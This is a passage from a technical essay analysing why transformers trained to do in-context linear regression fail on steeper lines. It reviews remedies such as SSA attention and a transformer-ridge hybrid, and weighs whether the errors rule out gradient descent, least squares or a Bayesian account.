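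The SSA paper reports a similar comparison for models trained on N(0, 1), in which softmax had an error of 45.35 at σ = 10 and the alternatives had errors between 60 and 104. The softmax figures may be shifted by one column. Those for σ = 8, 9 and 10 are 13.51, 27.99 and 45.35, close to the 11.9, 28.3 and 46.9 that the 2024 paper gives for σ = 7, 8 and 9 with the same architecture. If so, most of the alternatives are about as good as softmax, whose error at σ = 10 was 73.5 in the 2024 paper. Either way, the alternatives don't prevent large errors outside the training range.

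The set regressor's results are the hardest to reconcile with an explanation based on attention and normalization. The model passes each example (xⱼ, yⱼ) through a small feed-forward network, averages the resulting vectors, and gives the average and the query to a second feed-forward network, which outputs the prediction. It uses neither attention nor normalization. It learns the task well at σ = 1, but at σ = 10 its error is 41.92, almost as large as the zero predictor's.

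Neither the final normalization nor concentrated attention is necessary for the failure under coefficient shift. The normalization does rule out accurate predictions for arbitrarily large outputs, and concentrated attention plausibly explains the damage from a single extreme input. But the errors on moderately steep lines seem to have a more general cause, possibly that training never tests the network on larger outputs and so doesn't favor a rule that also works for them.

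### Remedies

Naim, Bhar, Bolte and Asher designed Scaled Signed Averaging (SSA) to keep attention from concentrating so quickly. They presented it at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It replaces the exponential in softmax, so that position i gets the weight

(1 + b|zᵢ|)^(n·sgn(zᵢ)) / Σₖ (1 + b|zₖ|)^(n·sgn(zₖ)),

where sgn(z) is 1 for positive scores and −1 for negative ones. Each head learns its own b > 0 and n ≥ 1, which adds only 192 parameters to a model with 12 layers of 8 heads.

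For positive scores, SSA's weight grows as a power of the score instead of exponentially. Take the scores 1, 1 and 10. Softmax gives the highest one 99.98% of the weight, while SSA with b = n = 1 gives it 11/15, or 73%. If all three scores become ten times larger, softmax moves closer to 100%, but SSA rises only to 82%, and scaling the scores further never takes it past about 83%. A larger n makes SSA put more weight on the highest scores, so a head can still learn to focus on a few positions.

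Naim and colleagues report that SSA substantially reduces the error on steeper lines and beats every alternative they tried. They show this gain only in plots, without error figures, so its size is hard to compare with the other results. In a language model with 114 million parameters, SSA also lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 21.86 to 19.73.

SSA's inventors acknowledge that it still struggles when the inputs and the functions both move far from the training distribution. It changes only the attention weights, so the bound from the final normalization still applies. Naim, Bolte and Asher did not include SSA among the attention variants in their 2026 experiments, so those experiments don't provide a direct comparison.

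Another approach, tried by Naim and colleagues, is to divide the example outputs in each prompt by their own scale, run the model, and multiply its prediction by the same scale. This reduced the error far from the training distribution but increased it around σ = 1, from 0.000009 to 0.10 at σ = 1 itself. Making a line ten times larger leaves the rescaled prompt unchanged but makes the final prediction ten times larger, so the squared error should grow by a factor of 100, to about 10 at σ = 10. That would be well below the standard model's 27.06, but still far from exact.

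Giving the training data more structure did not help. Every line is a sum of a constant and a multiple of x, so Naim and colleagues trained one model on these two components separately. Its error was 0.11 at σ = 1 and 44.91 at σ = 10. Training another model on combinations of the components in several fixed proportions gave errors of 0.01 and 43.53. Both models were much worse than the standard one on the original distribution, so these results do not test extrapolation alone.

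The most successful remedy was to build ridge regression into the network. In the transformer-ridge hybrid, a 12-layer transformer receives the inputs but not the example outputs, and turns each input into 16 numbers called features. The network adds a constant feature, and ridge regression then uses an exact formula to find the weights that best fit the example outputs. Multiplying all the example outputs by ten therefore multiplies the prediction by exactly ten.

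The hybrid's error rose roughly 100 times, from 0.0007 at σ = 1 to 0.08 at σ = 10, as expected when errors grow in proportion to the outputs. The hybrid is much less precise than the standard transformer on the training distribution, but its error at σ = 10 is more than 300 times smaller.

This robustness covers only the shift that ridge regression handles by design. The features still come from a transformer trained on a limited range of inputs, so they may not suit much larger values of x. The designer also has to know in advance that regression is the right method, whereas the appeal of in-context learning is that the model should work out from the examples how to predict.

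## Does the failure show that the models do not run gradient descent or least squares?

In 2024 Naim and colleagues drew a conclusion about the models' method from their errors on steep lines. The argument has this form:

1. A model that ran least squares or gradient descent on the examples would stay accurate under the shift.
2. The trained transformers do not stay accurate.
3. So they do not run least squares or gradient descent.

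Whether line 1 is true depends on the kind of shift. The evidence for line 2 is strong, although one earlier set of tests seems to contradict it. Whether line 3 follows is the hardest question, because a network might run an algorithm imperfectly, or only on numbers similar in size to those it was trained on.

### What the algorithms themselves would do

A least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the example outputs, and the weights depend only on the inputs. With examples at x = 1 and x = 2 and a query at 10, the prediction is −8y₁ + 9y₂. Outputs of 5 and 8 give 32, as before, and 50 and 80 give 320. Multiplying every example output by some number multiplies the prediction by the same number, a property called label-scale equivariance.

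Gradient descent has this property too, if it starts from zero and takes a fixed number of steps at a fixed learning rate. For a line through the origin, f(x) = wx, each step replaces w with

(1 − ηh)w + ηm,

where h is the average of xᵢ² and m is the average of xᵢyᵢ. The first step gives w = ηm. After any number of steps, w is still m times a factor that depends only on the inputs, η and the number of steps. Outputs that are ten times larger make m ten times larger, and therefore w as well. With an intercept, a matrix takes the place of h and the argument is the same.

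So neither gradient descent nor least squares loses accuracy relative to the size of the outputs under a coefficient shift. Making the coefficients ten times larger multiplies their squared error by 100. In the 2026 model trained on U(−1, 1), the error grew by a factor of about three million.

Failure on larger inputs is no evidence against gradient descent, because a model that ran the algorithm perfectly would fail on them too. Each step multiplies the error in w by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size and h is the mean squared input. If h is 1 and η is 0.5, every step halves the error, and 12 steps (one per layer, say) leave 1/4096 of it. Tripling the inputs raises h to 9, so each step multiplies the error by 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, and after 12 steps the error is more than three million times its starting size. Coefficient shift is therefore a better test of whether a model runs gradient descent.

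One of the input shifts is still informative. When the inputs move from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, their squares still fall between 0 and 1, so a learning rate that kept gradient descent stable before the shift also works after it. Plain gradient descent would therefore handle this shift, but the transformer failed on it. A variant that adjusts its steps with a matrix learned from the training inputs could also fail badly here, because the matrix would be fitted to positive inputs.

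The coefficient shift is also evidence against other methods the transformers might use. In 2026 Naim and colleagues tested kernel methods, which weight the examples by how similar their inputs are to the query. Nadaraya–Watson regression, a weighted average of the example outputs, had an error of 0.023 at σ = 1 and 2.75 at σ = 10. Kernel ridge regression with a polynomial kernel had an error that rose from 0.000022 to 0.0023. Both errors grew by a factor of 100 to 120, about as expected, because these predictions are also weighted sums of the outputs. If the transformers used any fixed method of this kind, their errors should have grown by a similar factor.

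### An apparent counterexample

In 2022, Garg and colleagues multiplied either the function's weights or the inputs by a factor between 1/3 and 3 and measured the error after 40 examples. They described the model as "relatively robust" to larger or smaller weights.

Their error measure is the squared error divided by 20, the number of dimensions. They mention no correction for the scale factor, so always answering 0 should give an error equal to the factor squared. The two calculated columns below assume no such correction was made. The last one shows how the error would grow if the model kept its original accuracy relative to the outputs.

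| Factor | Weights scaled | Inputs scaled | Zero predictor | Same relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.00007 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.00015 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 | 4 | 0.0024 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 | 9 | 0.0054 |

With tripled weights, the error is about five times what an equivariant method would have, but still only 0.3% of the zero predictor's. The 12-layer model from 2024 had an error of about 2% of the zero predictor's at σ = 3. So both groups found small errors at about three times the training scale. The large errors came at widths that Garg and colleagues did not test. Most of their tripled outputs were also still of a size that occurs in training, because 20 random weights already produce outputs with a standard deviation of about 4.5. (If their figures do include a correction for scale, tripling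 the weights made the model 46 times less accurate, and the two sets of results are closer still.)

So the disagreement is mostly about how to interpret the data. Garg and colleagues concluded that the model had learned linear regression "to some generality", and other tests support them. They trained the model without noise, but when they added noise to the example outputs, its error peaked near 20 examples, as it does for least squares. When all the inputs came from a random 10-dimensional subspace, its error fell to 0.0014 after 20 examples. A method that only averaged nearby examples would show neither pattern.

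The results on rescaled inputs are harder to explain with either algorithm. Least squares would have no error at any scale. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate that worked well on the original inputs would diverge on tripled inputs, but the transformer's error there was about 6% of the error from always answering 0. When the inputs were scaled to a third of their original size, the transformer did worse than always answering 0.

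### Could the right answer be there but cut off?

As described earlier, a model retrained without the final normalization still fails, and models make errors on unfamiliar lines even when the correct outputs are well within the models' limits. These results are some of the evidence against the explanation that the model computes the right line and only its output is limited.

In 2026 Naim and colleagues also tested equivariance directly. They took prompts from the training distribution, multiplied all the outputs by a number α, and compared the average size of the predictions before and after:

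r(α) = (average |prediction| with scaled outputs) / (α × average |prediction| with the original outputs).

For least squares, r(α) is 1 at every α. If multiplying the outputs by 10 only makes the predictions 5 times larger, r(10) is 0.5. The ratio fell well below 1 for the standard transformer, as it would if a correct answer were cut off. But it also fell well below 1 for the model without final normalization. Naim and colleagues concluded that the model does not follow a correct rule even when the bound is removed.

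That conclusion is a little too strong. Every layer normalizes the vectors it reads, so the update it adds to the residual stream has a maximum size, however large the example outputs are. At the query position, only the embedding of the query can grow without limit. For a query between −1 and 1, the prediction is therefore bounded even without the final normalization, and r(α) must eventually fall towards 0. The bound may be far above any output in the test, in which case it would not explain the result. But the test can only rule out a correct rule hidden by the final normalization, not one distorted by the earlier normalizations.

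The remedy of rescaling each prompt's outputs before running the model provides a better argument. An equivariant method would give the same answers with or without this step, but rescaling made the model far less accurate on lines from the training distribution. The rescaled outputs should mostly be no larger than those in training, so a limit on how large a number the model can handle is unlikely to explain the loss of accuracy. The model seems to depend on the mix of lines it was trained on.

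The problem also appears in a harder task. Naim and colleagues trained a transformer on random neural networks with 10 inputs, a setting inspired by TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. When they multiplied the target by 10, the error rose from 23% of the zero predictor's to 79%. An equivariant method would have stayed at 23%. (With an error that large on its own training distribution, though, this model had not fully learned the task to begin with.)

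### An approximation that works only on the training range

A more serious objection is that a network may run the algorithm approximately. Gradient descent needs products such as xᵢyᵢ, and a network may learn to multiply only numbers of the sizes that appeared in training. It could then fail on larger numbers and still be running gradient descent, just as a pocket calculator does multiplication even though it can't multiply two 50-digit numbers.

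Whether this objection succeeds depends on what it means to implement an algorithm. If the model has to match least squares on every prompt, no transformer with a final normalization implements it, because such a transformer's outputs are provably bounded. If the model only has to match least squares on prompts like those in training, these models implement it, but so does any other method that gives accurate answers on those prompts.

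The interesting claim, which falls between these two, is that the network computes the same intermediate quantities as the algorithm, at least over some range. Large errors outside that range can't refute this claim. Testing it requires examining the network's internals, as Akyürek and colleagues did in their probing experiments.

In 2024 Naim and colleagues examined the attention weights in the last layer and found that, after the first few predictions, one head spread its attention almost evenly over most of the prompt. They took this as further evidence that the model does not perform regression, since two points are enough to determine a line. This argument is weak because least squares and gradient descent, as usually computed, also sum over all the examples.

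Still, a calculator generalizes better than the transformer. It works on numbers that nobody has ever typed into it, up to a limit set by its design, whereas the 2026 model stops being accurate almost exactly where its training data end. Doubling the range of the coefficients should have multiplied the model's squared error by 4, but multiplied it by more than 4,000, to 0.04. Even if "runs least squares" is true of some internal steps, someone who knew only that would predict the model's behavior correctly on the training range and wrongly just outside it.

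### The Bayesian reading

Naim and colleagues note that several groups, including Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal in *In-context learning through the Bayesian prism* (2023), instead derive in-context learning from Bayesian principles. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible function, and updates those probabilities using the examples. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the functions' predictions, weighted by the updated probabilities. Since training minimizes squared error over a distribution of functions, an ideally trained model would make this prediction, with the training distribution as its prior.

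If the training coefficients all lie between −1 and 1, such a learner gives the line 3x a probability of zero. It has no reason to extrapolate to it. Suppose it puts the mismatch down to a little noise. With many examples, it then settles on the closest line it considers possible, which is f(x) = x. It would treat every steeper or higher line in the same way, cutting each coefficient off at −1 or 1. With inputs from U(−1, 1), its expected squared error works out at 4(σ − 1)³/(9σ):

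| | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 7 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learner limited to the training lines | 0.22 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 13.7 | 32.4 |
| Transformer trained on U(−1, 1) | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 27.06 |

The transformer does somewhat better than this learner at every width, so its errors are about what one would expect from a system that learned its training distribution well and nothing more general. This supports Naim and colleagues' conclusion that the model isn't running least squares, but it suggests that much of the failure comes from the training data rather than the architecture.

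This explanation is weaker for the 2024 baseline models. Their coefficients came from a normal distribution, which gives every line some probability, however small. An ideal Bayesian learner could therefore identify a line exactly from two noise-free points, even if its slope were 10, and would have no error at any σ. The 12-layer model had an error of 73.5 at σ = 10. But of the 32 million training lines, only about 18 would have had a slope beyond ±5, compared with about 62% of the test lines at σ = 10. Training barely penalized mistakes on such steep lines, so the model had little chance to become an ideal Bayesian learner for them.

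Prompts with a single example would help distinguish these accounts. For the point (0.5, 1.4) and a query at −1, least squares with the smallest coefficients that fit predicts 0.56, while a Bayesian learner whose prior limits both coefficients to between −1 and 1 predicts 0.05. The 2024 and 2026 tests leave out such predictions, which are the cases where the methods disagree most.

The Bayesian account has its own counterexample. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions of 10 variables. Each function's weights formed a vector of length 1, which is a point on a sphere. The training points came from a cap around one pole, and the researchers varied the cap's half-angle from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere).

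Models trained on small caps did well inside the cap and poorly outside it. Once the cap's half-angle reached about 120°, the error was low everywhere, even near the opposite pole, where there were no training functions. A Bayesian learner with the cap as its prior could not do this. The threshold stayed near 120° for models with 2, 3 and 10 layers. Above it, the models performed much like least squares, though their error did not reach zero after 10 examples. The models trained on small caps beat least squares when there were few examples, presumably because they had learned which functions were likely.

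So training can produce either a specialized method or a more general one, depending on how varied the functions are. But the generalization here is to weights that point in new directions, not to larger coefficients. When the weights have length 1 and the inputs are normally distributed, the outputs have the same distribution whichever way the weights point, so each individual number in a test prompt is distributed as it was in training. Goddard and colleagues also tried weights of other lengths and reported success for lengths below 1. This fits the failures on steep lines, where the outputs are larger than those in training.

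### Which models the argument covers

Several of the results that support gradient descent are about a single layer of linear attention rather than a standard transformer. Such a model predicts a weighted sum of the example outputs, so a coefficient shift cannot reduce its relative accuracy. This applies to the model that von Oswald and colleagues matched to gradient descent, and to the theorems of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. Naim and colleagues point out that those theorems assume linear attention and a special starting point for training, and that they consider shifts in the examples but not in the query. A proof that such a model tolerates new functions is consistent with an experiment in which a standard transformer doesn't. But linear attention is not enough by itself, since the 12-layer version that Naim and colleagues trained in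 2026 failed about as badly as the one with softmax.

Naim and colleagues tested a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, by giving it five solved problems, each with three points and only whole numbers, followed by a new sequence to complete. The error rose from almost nothing at σ = 1 to 5.5 at σ = 2, fell to 3.2 at σ = 3, then climbed again. They thought the model sometimes seemed to use a strategy like regression.

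This test has little bearing on the argument. The small transformers were trained at σ = 1, but that value has no special status for a model trained on text, so the errors at larger σ don't show what happens when Llama leaves its training range. They may just reflect the difficulty of longer arithmetic without writing anything down. The drop between σ = 2 and σ = 3 also suggests that a few very wrong answers dominate some of the averages. A current model that can write out its working or run a short program could fit the line explicitly, so its accuracy wouldn't show whether its layers carry out regression on their own.
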